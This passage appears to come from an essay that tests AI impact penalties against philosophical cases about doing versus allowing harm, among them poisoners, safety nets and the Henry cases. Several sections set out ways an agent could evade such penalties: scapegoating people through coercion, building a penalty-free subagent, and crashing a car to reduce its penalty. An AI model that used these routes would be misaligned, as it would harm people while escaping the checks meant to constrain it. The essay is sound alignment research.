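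Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds the agents to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the probability of the bad outcome. Agents who have not yet joined the group act to make that outcome as unlikely as possible. If A joins first, its dose raises the probability of death from 0 to 1, and if A joins second, its dose adds nothing. A and B therefore each get a share of one half. Each robot now scores −40 when both poison the glass, while a robot that abstains receives no penalty, so both abstain whenever β is above 20.

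Mu and Najib illustrate the method with two cars approaching a snowy junction. The first would fail to stop 20% of the time if it braked, and the second 60% of the time. Neither brakes, and they crash. The first car's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's 0.24, since the first had a better chance of preventing the crash. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

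The same arithmetic gives Franz and Hans one half each. Hans never touches the victim, but his policy of stepping in would have been enough to bring about the death. A designer who accepts Howard-Snyder's verdict would want to assign Franz the full share.

### Describing the death more finely

Bennett's simpler repair was to consider the event of Victor's dying no later than a particular time *T*, since nobody could prevent him from dying eventually. Most of the ways Sassan could have behaved would have kept Victor alive a little past *T*, so Sassan's connection to that event is positive.

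An impact penalty can also take account of time. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for every second in which Victor is dead but would be alive in the baseline. If Baxter would have fired two seconds later, the robot does receive a penalty, but it is only 2, which would hardly deter a killer. If nobody else had been waiting to kill Victor and he had forty years left to live, the penalty would have been more than a billion.

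Howard-Snyder removed even the two seconds. Suppose Victor is exposed for only an instant, and Baxter stands closer or has a faster gun. Baxter can then wait until Sassan has missed his last chance and still kill Victor at exactly *T*. To answer the objection that Victor would have died from a different bullet, Howard-Snyder gave Baxter a switch that fires Sassan's own gun. Bennett could still describe the event as Victor's being killed by Sassan, but that would beg the question, because his account was meant to determine whether Sassan killed Victor.

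A designer has less reason to worry about begging the question and could record who fired. But the deviation measure would also have to assign a large value to this difference. Relative reachability and attainable utility would register almost no difference, because the same man is dead in both worlds and the robot can reach nearly the same futures from either. To get a penalty of β, the designer would have to specify that a killing by the robot is bad in itself and tell the program which deaths count as one.

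In 2018 Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed his own penalty, which relied on describing outcomes in fine detail. If an asteroid is about to strike the Earth, an agent with this penalty is still penalized for causing similar destruction, unless its impact comes at the same time step, in the same way and on the same objects. He thought this closed the loophole for an agent with perfect foresight, but Howard-Snyder's cases meet all three conditions.

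### What actually caused the death

Another approach is to ask which of the possible causes actually produced the death. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. Two camps lie close together, one housing refugees and the other housing rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone bombs one camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. They would have died either way, but intuitively the drone harmed them. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result.

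Beckers and colleagues work through the method for a similar case, in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. Applied to the drone, it starts with a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each one that depends on others:

- *B* is 1 if the drone bombs the refugees, and *A* is 1 if the rebels attack.
- *K* = *B*. The bomb kills the refugees if the drone drops it.
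- *L* = *A* and not *K*. The rebels kill the refugees if they attack and find them alive.
- *D* = *K* or *L*. The refugees are dead if either has killed them.

In the actual events, *B*, *A*, *K* and *D* are 1 and *L* is 0. If we change only *B* to 0, *L* becomes 1 and the refugees still die, so the ordinary comparison with inaction shows no difference.

The definition of actual causation allows more than this. Bombing, rather than not bombing, caused the refugees to die rather than live if three conditions hold:

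1. The bombing and the deaths both happened.
2. The refugees survive if we set *B* to 0 while holding some other variables at their actual values.
3. The proposed cause includes nothing superfluous.

For the second condition, we can hold *L* at 0 because the rebels did not actually kill anybody. Setting *B* to 0 then gives *D* = 0, so the bombing caused the deaths. A world in which rebels attack a camp and kill no one is strange, but we imagine it only to separate the bomb's contribution from the rebels', not to predict what would have happened.

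On this account, an agent harms a victim when it causes an outcome that is worse for the victim than the contrasting outcome and has a utility below a default utility *d*. If life is worth 1, death is worth 0 and *d* is 1, the drone harmed the refugees. A penalty of β for each such harm would also apply in full to Franz and Sassan. But if the designer set *d* at 0 because the refugees would have died anyway, no outcome could fall below it, and the penalty would disappear again.

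Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of default open. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but merely fails to benefit a waiter in a country without tipping, even though the causal model is the same in both places.

The two poisoned doses get a different result from the bomb. If we remove A's dose and leave B's in place, the man still dies, and no other variable that we could hold fixed would save him. The cause is therefore the pair of doses, and each dose is only part of it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for investigating accidents among fleets of robots, turn this into a number. Their program first discards any command whose effects never reached the outcome. It then gives each remaining cause a grade of

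1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

Here |*X*| is the number of commands that make up the cause and |*W*| is the number of variables held fixed. Each poisoner gets a grade of one half because *X* contains both doses. If the man would have survived either dose alone, each dose would be a cause by itself, with a grade of 1.

Du and Chen stress that these grades are not shares and need not add up to one. If a designer multiplied them by β, the penalties would total 2β for a death that required both robots, but only β for a death that either could have caused alone. The Shapley value gives each robot one half in both cases. In a model that includes Hans's readiness to step in, Franz also gets a grade of only one half, because Hans's inaction has to be held fixed. Hans gets zero, which improves on the Shapley value, but Franz's grade is still reduced because he had a substitute.

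### Choosing what to hold fixed

Richens and colleagues measure counterfactual harm by comparing an action with a default action, and they handle preemption by blocking a causal path. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. To find the direct harm, Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice left the clubs alone but keep Eve's actual behavior, which was to steal nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in this comparison, so Alice harmed him.

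Richens and colleagues block the path in some cases but not in others. In one case, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from taking two. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal model, but they think that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not, in the sense that matters morally. They therefore block the path in the theft and leave it open in the shooting.

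Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which they see no harm, but which counts as harm under the rival definition. A soldier is drowning, and his officer is standing on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter fires. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer's decision to stay therefore counts as a cause of the death and as a harm, although nothing he could have done would have saved the soldier.

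The officer's case has the same structure as Franz's. In both, a different choice would have led someone else to do the killing, and the victim survives only if we hold that other person's inaction fixed. The definition attributes harm to Franz, as it should, but it also attributes harm to the officer, because it allows omissions to be causes, so it cannot by itself distinguish doing harm from allowing it. With Richens's method, the designer can make staying on the bank the default action, and the method then attributes no harm to the officer.

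Either method requires much more from the designer than an ordinary impact penalty does:

- A causal model has to distinguish deaths from the bomb from deaths in the attack. A simulator that records only who is alive would not be enough.
- The designer must list the options. Beckers and colleagues describe a car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because he would have been worse off. If the car could have alerted Bob, and he would have steered clear, it did strictly harm him.
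- A utility function has to say how good each outcome is for the person affected.
- The designer has to choose a default utility for one method, or a default action and the paths to block for the other.

The search over variables to hold fixed also becomes intractable as models grow. Beckers and colleagues expect the models needed for questions of harm to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt this because even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

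### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

Suppose the designer supplies all this and a robot in Franz's place now refuses to torture the victim. If Hans does it instead and the victim dies in the same way, what has the penalty achieved?

Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He had some sympathy with it when someone else really would do the same thing, and little with people who refuse only to avoid doing the wrong themselves. But he thought people stretch the excuse too far. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say he made no noticeable difference to anyone. Glover counted each bean as a hundredth of a lunch, so each bandit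 is still responsible for a whole lunch.

This does not settle the case of the poisoned glass, where removing one dose saves no fraction of a life. In the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a similar case in which two people shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. By this principle, both poisoners act wrongly, which supports the joint baseline. It is less clear that Franz does, because Hans has not yet done anything that could belong to the set.

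Parfit also warned against dividing results into shares. Suppose four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and five are available, including me. If I join three of the others, my share is 25 lives. If I go elsewhere, I can save ten other people by myself, and the fifth person will take my place. If I choose the larger share, I join the rescue and those ten people die.

Shared penalties can go wrong in the same way. Suppose B is certain to poison the glass, and a gang will release a hostage if A adds a dose too. A's share of the penalty is 50 and its reward for the poisoning is 10, so it refuses unless the designer has assigned the hostage's release a reward of more than 40. If A refuses, the man still dies and the hostage stays captive. With an ordinary inaction baseline, A receives no penalty for the man's death, so it adds the dose and the gang releases the hostage. The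 zero penalty that seems outrageous for Sassan gives the better outcome here, and nothing in the penalty formula distinguishes the two cases.

### Clinging and scapegoating

An agent can also get someone else to do harm on its behalf. In the 2018 post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, Turner argued that a penalty invites this if it ignores other people's choices, but that including those choices makes the agent "clingy", meaning it has a reason to control what people do with the results of its work. Suppose a robot pushes a vase to within a man's reach, and he decides to break it. The vase would be whole if the robot had been idle from the start, so the initial inaction baseline penalizes the robot for the man's decision and gives it a reason to stop him.

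His remedy compares acting with not acting at each step of the robot's plan. In both branches, people behave as if they had seen the robot carry out the plan. The man's decision appears in both, so it cancels out and the robot is not penalized for it. But the robot could now threaten the man until he broke the vase, and the broken vase would cancel out as well. TurnTrout calls this scapegoating. The robot could even hire a gunman to take Baxter's role, so that the gunman will shoot Victor in both branches, and then shoot Victor itself.

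A commenter on the post doubted that penalizing an agent for people's reactions must make it clingy. The commenter argued that immobilizing people is itself a large effect, so the agent might avoid influencing them instead. Turner replied that he did not know how to count stopping people from having effects as impact without also giving the agent a strong incentive to offset. He also did not see how to distinguish a man who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for his own reasons, unless the designer made value judgments about acceptable influence.

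He guessed that a solution, if one existed, might use something like the Shapley value. But in the vase example, Mu and Najib's version gives the robot and the man half the blame each, whether the robot threatens him or just puts the vase within his reach, because in both cases the vase breaks only if both act. The robot therefore can't escape all blame, but the formula doesn't distinguish coercing the man from leaving him free to choose.

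*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) is about robots that cooperate, so coercion does not arise. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes little trouble, but several at once keep people from getting through. A central program calculates the joint penalty and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it. The robots then plan again, giving their tasks priority over reducing the penalty. A method that penalized each robot only for the difference it alone makes would assign little penalty to any of them, because eleven robots block a corridor hardly more than ten do.

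Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested their method on two small wheeled robots, using a map on which some damage was unavoidable. Without a penalty, the robots were in damaging states about 40% of the time. Penalizing each robot for the difference it made individually left the figure at 39%, while a version of their method reduced it to 10%.

They assume that no robot does significant damage alone, which excludes the poisoned glass case. Their formula would divide the penalty equally between the two poisoners. But it gives every robot a minimum level of blame, to avoid negative values. If a third robot stood idle in the room, unable to save the man, it would receive a third of the penalty, as much as each poisoner.

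### Risks that other developers already pose

AI companies have used a version of the excuse in their own safety rules. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards its most capable models require. Under its marginal risk clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, on the ground that the baseline risk has already risen. OpenAI must first confirm that the baseline risk has risen and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

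These conditions address part of the poisoned glass problem. OpenAI cannot justify its actions by what a rival is expected to do, and two companies with the same rule could not keep undercutting each other on safety, since each would have to stay safer than the other.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more permissive, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. A developer that is about to pass the threshold resembles Baxter before he fires, and two developers approaching it together could each cite the other to justify lowering its safeguards, as the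 two poisoners cite each other.

The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. This goes further than Franz's excuse, which is only that his refusal would save nobody. Anthropic's argument depends on predicting what its competitors would do, and their decisions depend partly on what they expect Anthropic to do.

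## A firefighter's net: removing protection and withdrawing aid

Franz and Sassan each killed someone whom another person stood ready to kill. In a different group of cases, a barrier is holding back a harm that would otherwise reach the victim, and the agent takes the barrier away. Philosophers call these safety-net cases. A standard example comes from McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*. A man jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter quickly sets up a self-standing net below him. The story then continues in one of two ways:

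- The firefighter moves the net to catch five other people, and the man hits the ground.
- The firefighter goes off to help elsewhere, the man's enemy takes the net away, and the man hits the ground.

McMahan thinks that the firefighter lets the man die and that the enemy kills him, although both do the same thing to the same net. Other examples in the debate are less dramatic:

- A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. In a matching case, the patient's enemy sneaks into the hospital and turns the machine off.
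- A man has given his accountant full power of attorney. Through a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save the lives of people in a remote village. The man phones to cancel the gift, and the villagers die.
- An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and somebody pulls the lever that opens the trap door.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most readers think the doctor and the man on the phone seem to allow harm, while the man's enemy and the hangman seem to do harm. All four remove something that was keeping a person alive.

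### Four ways to classify a removal

Quinn and Bennett count every active removal as doing harm, because the victim dies as a result of something the agent did. On this view, the man who telephones to cancel the gift kills the villagers. Quinn thought "special amendments" might avoid such results, but he never explained them, as Woollard points out in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*.

Foot classes enabling harm as a way of allowing it, and she is usually read as holding that anyone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm. Samuel Rickless defends this position. He argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment about the net, and that a passer-by who moved it to save five people would merely allow the man's death. He treats the gallows differently because nothing threatened the condemned man until somebody pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a new harmful sequence.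 Rickless needs some exception of this kind because, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, the trigger of many guns works by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks that a gunman merely allows his victim to die.

McMahan and Woollard classify some removals as doing harm and others as allowing it. Woollard answers the point about malice with a pair of cases in which the motive stays the same. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. Woollard thinks that if he takes back his own net from under the first man, he merely allows the man to die and acts permissibly, but if the net belongs to the first man, he does harm and acts wrongly.

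A fourth group of philosophers put safety-net cases in a category of their own, though they disagree about what it contains:

- Matthew Hanser calls the category "preventing people from being saved". He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, unless the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent.
- Timothy Hall calls it denying resources. He thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of pushing someone under water or of failing to throw a rope.
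- Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling. The agent does something relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process connects the action to the victim. They think people must accept greater costs to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater costs still to avoid doing it.

Barry and Øverland also have some experimental support. Their studies with Matthew Lindauer found that people treat removing a barrier as distinct from both doing and allowing harm. This is evidence about how people classify cases, so a critic could still reply that those classifications are mistaken.

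### McMahan's test

Under McMahan's test, removing a protective barrier counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet working. Any other removal counts as doing harm.

The firefighter passes the test because he set up the net himself and it had not yet caught anyone. The respirator was already working, but it kept drawing on the hospital's resources, so McMahan does not regard it as self-sustaining. The gift was the man's own money, and it had not yet reached the village. The enemies fail because they provided nothing. McMahan also lets one person act on behalf of another, or as part of a team, so the result is the same if another firefighter moves the net.

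Suppose a builder fits a steel brace under a cracked balcony. The brace holds the balcony up by itself for a year, and then the builder removes it while a family is standing on the balcony. He provided the protection, but it was self-sustaining and in operation, so under the test he has killed them rather than let them die.

The gallows is a difficult case. If the trap door belongs to the hangman, only the hangman's property is holding the condemned man up. That support may then count as aid that is not self-sustaining, in which case pulling the lever would merely allow a death.

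McMahan's later book, *The Ethics of Killing*, repeats the account, and *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) criticizes it for relying on ownership. McMahan says that aid can fail to be self-sustaining, even when it needs no further action, if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider", which the provider may rightly take back. Being self-sustaining is thus not a purely physical property, and the test seems to class some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. This makes it circular to use the test to support the view that letting die is easier to justify than killing.

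The same article offers a definition without moral terms. You let something happen if it would have happened even if you had made no decision, for instance because you were unconscious. Under this definition, withdrawing working aid always counts as causing the death, whoever provided the aid. The article applies this to Tony Bland, a British patient in a persistent vegetative state whose feeding tube doctors removed after a ruling by the Law Lords in 1993. The judges regarded the removal as letting him die. Under the article's definition, removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty bag of nutrition would have been letting him die.

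Woollard explicitly accepts the role of ownership. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair, 2015), a review of her book, gives the example of a car rolling towards a cliff with a rock in its path. Someone who moves the rock merely allows the driver to die, but does harm if the driver owned the rock and had put it there as protection. Under McMahan's test, both cases are doing harm, because the person who moved the rock had not provided it.

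Woollard's account also depends on what people normally take for granted, and Blair objects to this. A woman removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief who steals it crashes and dies. Woollard can say that the woman did harm because people expect cars to have brakes. Blair asks us to imagine a place where owners often remove their brake cables and thieves know it. Woollard's account then seems to imply that the woman only allowed the death, but Blair thinks she still did harm.

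### The cases under the two inaction baselines

None of these philosophers was writing about impact penalties, but we can apply the definitions of the two baselines to their cases. Suppose a robot takes the agent's place in each case. Its measure is loss-only, so it receives a penalty of β for each person who dies but would have lived in the baseline, and gets no credit for rescues. The program uses inaction rollouts. The robot started before it gave any aid, and nobody else would have given that aid.

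| What the robot does | McMahan's test | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its own net to catch five others | Allowing | 0 | β |
| Takes away a firefighter's net | Doing | β | β |
| Unplugs a patient it connected, to save five | Allowing | 0 | β |
| Turns off a respirator that a doctor connected | Doing | β | β |
| Cancels an accountant's gift to a village | Allowing | 0 if it appointed the accountant after it started, otherwise β per villager | β per villager |
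| Opens the trap door of someone else's gallows | Doing | β | β |
| Lets go of a rope on which it is holding a climber | Allowing | 0 | 0 |
| Removes a brace it fitted a year ago | Doing | 0 | β per person |

The initial inaction baseline separates the firefighter from the enemy without any information about property. There would have been no net if the firefighter had done nothing from the start, but the firefighter's net would still have been there if the enemy had done nothing. The baseline therefore tracks who provided the aid, which is the first part of McMahan's test.

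The stepwise baseline penalizes every removal in the table except letting go of the rope. In this respect it resembles the views of Quinn and Bennett and, even more closely, the 2005 definition. If the robot's grip fails when it is idle, the climber would fall even if the robot did nothing, so letting go changes nothing relative to the baseline. In a case like Tony Bland's, the stepwise baseline would penalize a robot for pulling out the tube but not for failing to hang the next bag.

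A designer may find this hard to accept because it rewards the robot for giving help that lasts only as long as the robot keeps providing it. Suppose the robot earns 10 for each person it saves and β is 100. If it has set up a self-standing net for one person, moving the net to save five others scores 50 − 100 = −50, while leaving it in place scores 10, so the robot leaves it and the five die. If the robot had been holding the net by hand, it could have left the one person without penalty and saved the five, scoring 50. A robot that expects further emergencies therefore has a reason to hold nets by hand, even though a self-standing net would free it to do other work.

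### Where the initial baseline goes wrong

The initial baseline gives the wrong result for the brace. Without the robot, the balcony would have collapsed a year ago, so the robot incurs no penalty for removing the brace, just as it would incur none for putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

The penalty also depends on whether this particular robot has provided the protection since a particular starting time, whereas McMahan's test allows for teams. If one robot sets up the net and another moves it to save five people, the second robot incurs a penalty of β, because the net is part of its baseline. The designer could avoid this by using a baseline in which the whole fleet stands idle. A restart causes a similar problem. If somebody switches the firefighter robot off and on again after it has set up the net, and the program treats the restart as the new starting time, moving the net incurs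 a penalty of β, although the same move would have incurred none before the restart.

The penalty for cancelling the gift also depends on the starting time. A robot that appointed the accountant itself incurs no penalty for the phone call, because there would have been no gift without the appointment, but one that took over the account afterwards is penalized for every villager. McMahan's verdict is the same in both cases because the money belongs to the client.

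The robot may also provide protection that it does not own. Suppose the net belongs to the man on the roof, and the robot takes it out of his garage and sets it up. If the robot then removes the net, a penalty measured against the initial baseline does not count the removal, because the net would have stayed in the garage if the robot had never acted. But Woollard would say that the robot had done harm, because the net belonged to the man.

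A designer may not want McMahan's verdict even when the net belongs to the robot's owner. Woollard imagines someone who takes back his own net only because heat from the fire might damage its expensive frame. She reports that many people would call this murder, but would not say the same of refusing to put the net there at all. She explains the difference by separating action and inaction from doing and allowing harm. Taking the net back is an action, even though it allows harm instead of doing it. The initial baseline penalizes neither taking the net back nor refusing to place it, so a robot would let the man die to save the frame whenever the frame was worth more to it than the rescue.

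However, both baselines avoid Blair's problem with the brake cable. As long as the forecast includes the theft, the thief would have lived if the robot had left the cable alone, whatever the local custom. Both baselines also handle a case that Blair thinks Woollard's account gets wrong. Someone pushes a car downhill, and the resulting landslide washes away a rock that would have stopped it. On Woollard's account, the push seems to count as allowing harm because the driver's death depends on the absence of the rock. Under either baseline, the robot incurs a penalty of β for the push.

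### Combining the baselines

Two ways of combining the penalties both fail to reproduce McMahan's verdicts. Penalizing the robot only when both baselines do would penalize the enemy and spare the firefighter, but it would also spare the builder who removes the brace. Penalizing the robot when either baseline does would penalize the builder, but also the firefighter.

McMahan treats moving the firefighter's net differently from removing the brace, and no other combination of the two penalties can reproduce that distinction. For each victim, both actions receive a penalty of 0 under the initial baseline and β under the stepwise one, so any rule that uses only these numbers must treat them alike.

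The program could also record whether the protection is already working. The designer would then penalize an action if the initial baseline penalizes it, or if the stepwise baseline penalizes it and the protection is already working. This rule gets the net, the brace and the rope right, but it penalizes the doctor who unplugs the respirator, since the machine was working and would have kept running if the doctor had done nothing. To exempt the doctor, the program would also need to record that the respirator uses the hospital's resources and that the doctor may reassign them.

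McMahan's critics consider this reliance on rights a mistake in the analysis of killing. But a designer who only wants good behaviour doesn't need a morally neutral definition, and hospitals already have rules about who may reassign a machine. The practical difficulty is that someone has to write down who is entitled to what.

Barry and Øverland's middle category suggests a separate penalty for removing protection, smaller than the penalty for doing harm directly. Suppose this penalty is 20 and saving a person is still worth 10. Moving the net to save five people then scores 30, against 10 for leaving it, so the robot moves it. Taking the net back to protect a frame worth 15 scores −5, so the robot leaves it. Neither inaction baseline alone gives both results at a β of 100. With the initial baseline, the robot would take the net back for the frame, and with the stepwise baseline, it would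 not move the net to save the five. But under the separate penalty, the robot would refuse to move its own net to save one person instead of another, which Woollard permits the husband to do for Violet. The program would also have to recognize when an action works by removing a barrier, and it could easily get this wrong, as the example of the gun shows.

McMahan doubted how much these classifications should matter. At the end of his article, in a passage quoted on the web page *doing and allowing*, he compared killing one person to save two with letting the two die. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of a human life. If he is right, a designer should be cautious about any rule under which the robot leaves five people to die because of how it would have to move the net.

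### An agent that builds a helper

The robot could also get something else to remove the net. Turner had already worried in 2018 about an agent that threatens a person into doing harm. In 2020 Armstrong described an agent that builds its own accomplice, which he called a subagent. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* sets out the argument in a few steps:

1. The agent builds a helper that pursues the same reward but has no impact penalty.
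2. From then on, the agent takes only the null action.
3. The agent's latest action is then always the null action, so the actual state and the stepwise baseline are identical.
4. The penalty is therefore zero at every later step, whatever the helper does.

This assumes a deterministic world, but it holds for any deviation measure, because the distance between two identical states is zero. If the helper takes the net from under the falling man, the agent receives no penalty. Only a penalty for building the helper could deter the agent.

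One reader replied that inaction rollouts produce that penalty. When the agent switches the helper on, the forecast includes the helper taking the net, so the agent receives the penalty for the man's death in advance.

In *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that the designer would have to define what counts as a subagent, which he thought was probably impossible. The reader answered that the program only needs to recognize the state of the world before the helper existed. Armstrong's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that a penalty for building the helper is not enough unless it exceeds the penalty for doing the job safely. A designer will have set β low enough for the agent to do some useful work, and building a helper might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing that work.

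The open door example shows how this could happen. With the stepwise baseline and an absolute measure, an agent that opens the front door and later closes it is penalized twice. If it instead builds a helper that opens and closes the door, and the program compares only the end of each forecast, the agent gets no penalty for the door because it is shut in both forecasts. The reader accepted that building a helper in effect moves the agent from the stepwise baseline to an initial inaction baseline that begins when the helper is built.

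Rollouts also give the agent no reason to supervise what it has built. If the helper behaves worse than forecast, the next baseline includes the damage, because it will happen if the agent stays idle. An absolute measure would even penalize the agent for switching the helper off in time to prevent the damage.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the result depends on the deviation measure. With Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of facts about the world, the agent is penalized for any fact the helper changes as if it had made the change itself. Attainable utility measures how well the agent itself could do at various goals, so it may not count a helper's abilities. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong concludes that a helper can undermine a penalty for gaining power but not a penalty for losing it. To avoid the penalty for gaining power, the agent has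 to give up some control, because a helper that obeyed its orders would add to what the agent could do.

Armstrong points out that the helper need not be intelligent and could even be a boulder that the agent sets rolling. Extending the penalty to everything the helper could have done makes little sense for a boulder, which can't choose where to roll. He traces the problem to penalties defined by an agent's future options, which the agent can evade by restricting those options, and using a helper is only one way to do so.

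In the comments, a reader gave the example of a child who breaks a vase. Whether his parents are responsible depends on his age and much else, so the reader expected that impact measures for complex settings would need detailed knowledge of those settings. Turner disagreed. He thought simple measures had already worked in complex environments and called responsibility "a red herring" in measuring impact. That may be true of a penalty intended only to stop an agent from gaining power, but it is less convincing for the net, where the firefighter and the enemy cause the same death and differ only in their relation to the net and the victim.

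### Handing over the ladder

Suppose the enemy cannot reach the net and asks the robot for a ladder. The robot knows why he wants it and hands it over, and the enemy takes the net away. If nobody else had a ladder, the man would have lived if the robot had refused. Under both inaction baselines, the robot's penalty is β, the same as if it had taken the net itself, as long as the stepwise forecast includes the enemy's next move.

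Anthropic sets a less uniform standard for its deployed Claude models in the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it intends for them. Anthropic asks Claude to hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. It also distinguishes Claude's responsibility for not causing harm from intervening to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to address. By this standard, handing over the ladder would still count against the robot, but less than taking the net.

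An impact penalty could imitate this by being reduced, for example by half, when another person's free choice comes between the robot and the harm. The reduction must not apply to helpers that the robot has built. Suppose β is 100 and the robot gets a reward of 60 if the net disappears. It will not take the net itself, because the full penalty would bring its score to −40. If the penalty were also halved for a helper's actions, building a helper to take the net would score 10. To prevent this, the program would have to distinguish a person's free choice from the behaviour of a machine, including one that the robot has designed to look independent.

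## A car on a winding road: what counts as doing nothing

A firefighter robot that does nothing leaves its net in place. Doing nothing is harder to define for a robot driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues use a null action that in effect switches the agent off for one time step, and they give an example in which this definition fails. An agent is driving along a winding road. If it takes the null action at any point, the car leaves the road and crashes. Because a crash is always the default outcome, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

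The trouble comes from how the program computes the stepwise inaction baseline. Suppose the agent takes a bend too fast and the coffee tips over. The program compares two inaction rollouts, one where the agent lets go of the wheel just before the bend and one where it lets go just after. Both end in a wreck with coffee all over the seats, so the agent isn't penalized for the spill. Nor is it penalized for harming anything else the crash would have damaged, including the passengers. Similarly, a surgical robot would incur no penalty for a careless cut if stopping halfway through the operation would leave the patient to bleed to death.

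The initial inaction baseline works better if the car was parked when the agent started, because in that baseline the coffee is still in its cup. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. In that case, the car in the baseline crashes at the first bend and stays wrecked. With an absolute measure, the agent would incur a penalty at every later step for keeping the car on the road, and it could reduce the penalty by crashing after it collects its fare.

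Lindner and colleagues conclude that inaction is often a safe baseline for something like a cleaning robot, but not for a task that requires continuous control. They think designers cannot use impact penalties for such tasks until someone finds a safe baseline. They also describe a problem that arises even when inaction is harmless. In a chaotic environment, just moving can change the weather, so every ordinary action leads to a world very different from the one inaction would have produced. A high β stops the agent from ever acting, but a β low enough to let it move may not stop it from causing a hurricane, because a hurricane and a harmless change in the weather can be equally far from the baseline. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions.

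### Keeping still, switching off and neglecting a job

"Doing nothing" can mean keeping one's body still, being absent as an agent, or failing to do a job. Philosophers have devised cases in which someone does nothing in one of these senses but not in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of Quinn's cases about a man called Henry. In the first, falling dust will complete a small circuit and trigger an explosion that kills Bill, but only if Henry does not move at all. Any movement prevents this. In the second, any movement will trip a motion detector and set off the explosion. Intuitively, Henry merely lets Bill die if he keeps still in the dust case, but kills him if he waves an arm in the detector case. Quinn adds that Henry may keep still to save five other people, but may not trip the detector to save five.

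The two cases are objections to Bennett's account, which classifies conduct by how many of the alternatives would have avoided the harm. In one case, most of Henry's possible movements would save Bill from the dust, and in the other, most would trip the detector, so the account classifies both cases the wrong way round.

A robot in Henry's place might have a motorized arm that sags when the power is off. With the stepwise baseline and a loss-only measure, the robot's penalty at the critical moment would depend on how the designer defines the null action.

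| What the robot does | Common judgment | Null action: hold the arm still | Null action: switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps still, so the dust closes the circuit | Lets Bill die | 0 | β |
| Moves its arm and trips the detector | Kills Bill | β | 0 |

The penalty matches Quinn's verdicts if the baseline is holding the arm still, but reverses them if the baseline is switching off, because the arm sags without power. In the dust case, the sagging arm would disturb the dust and save Bill, so the robot is penalized for keeping still. In the detector case, the sagging arm would trip the detector, so Bill dies in the baseline and the robot can wave its arm without penalty.

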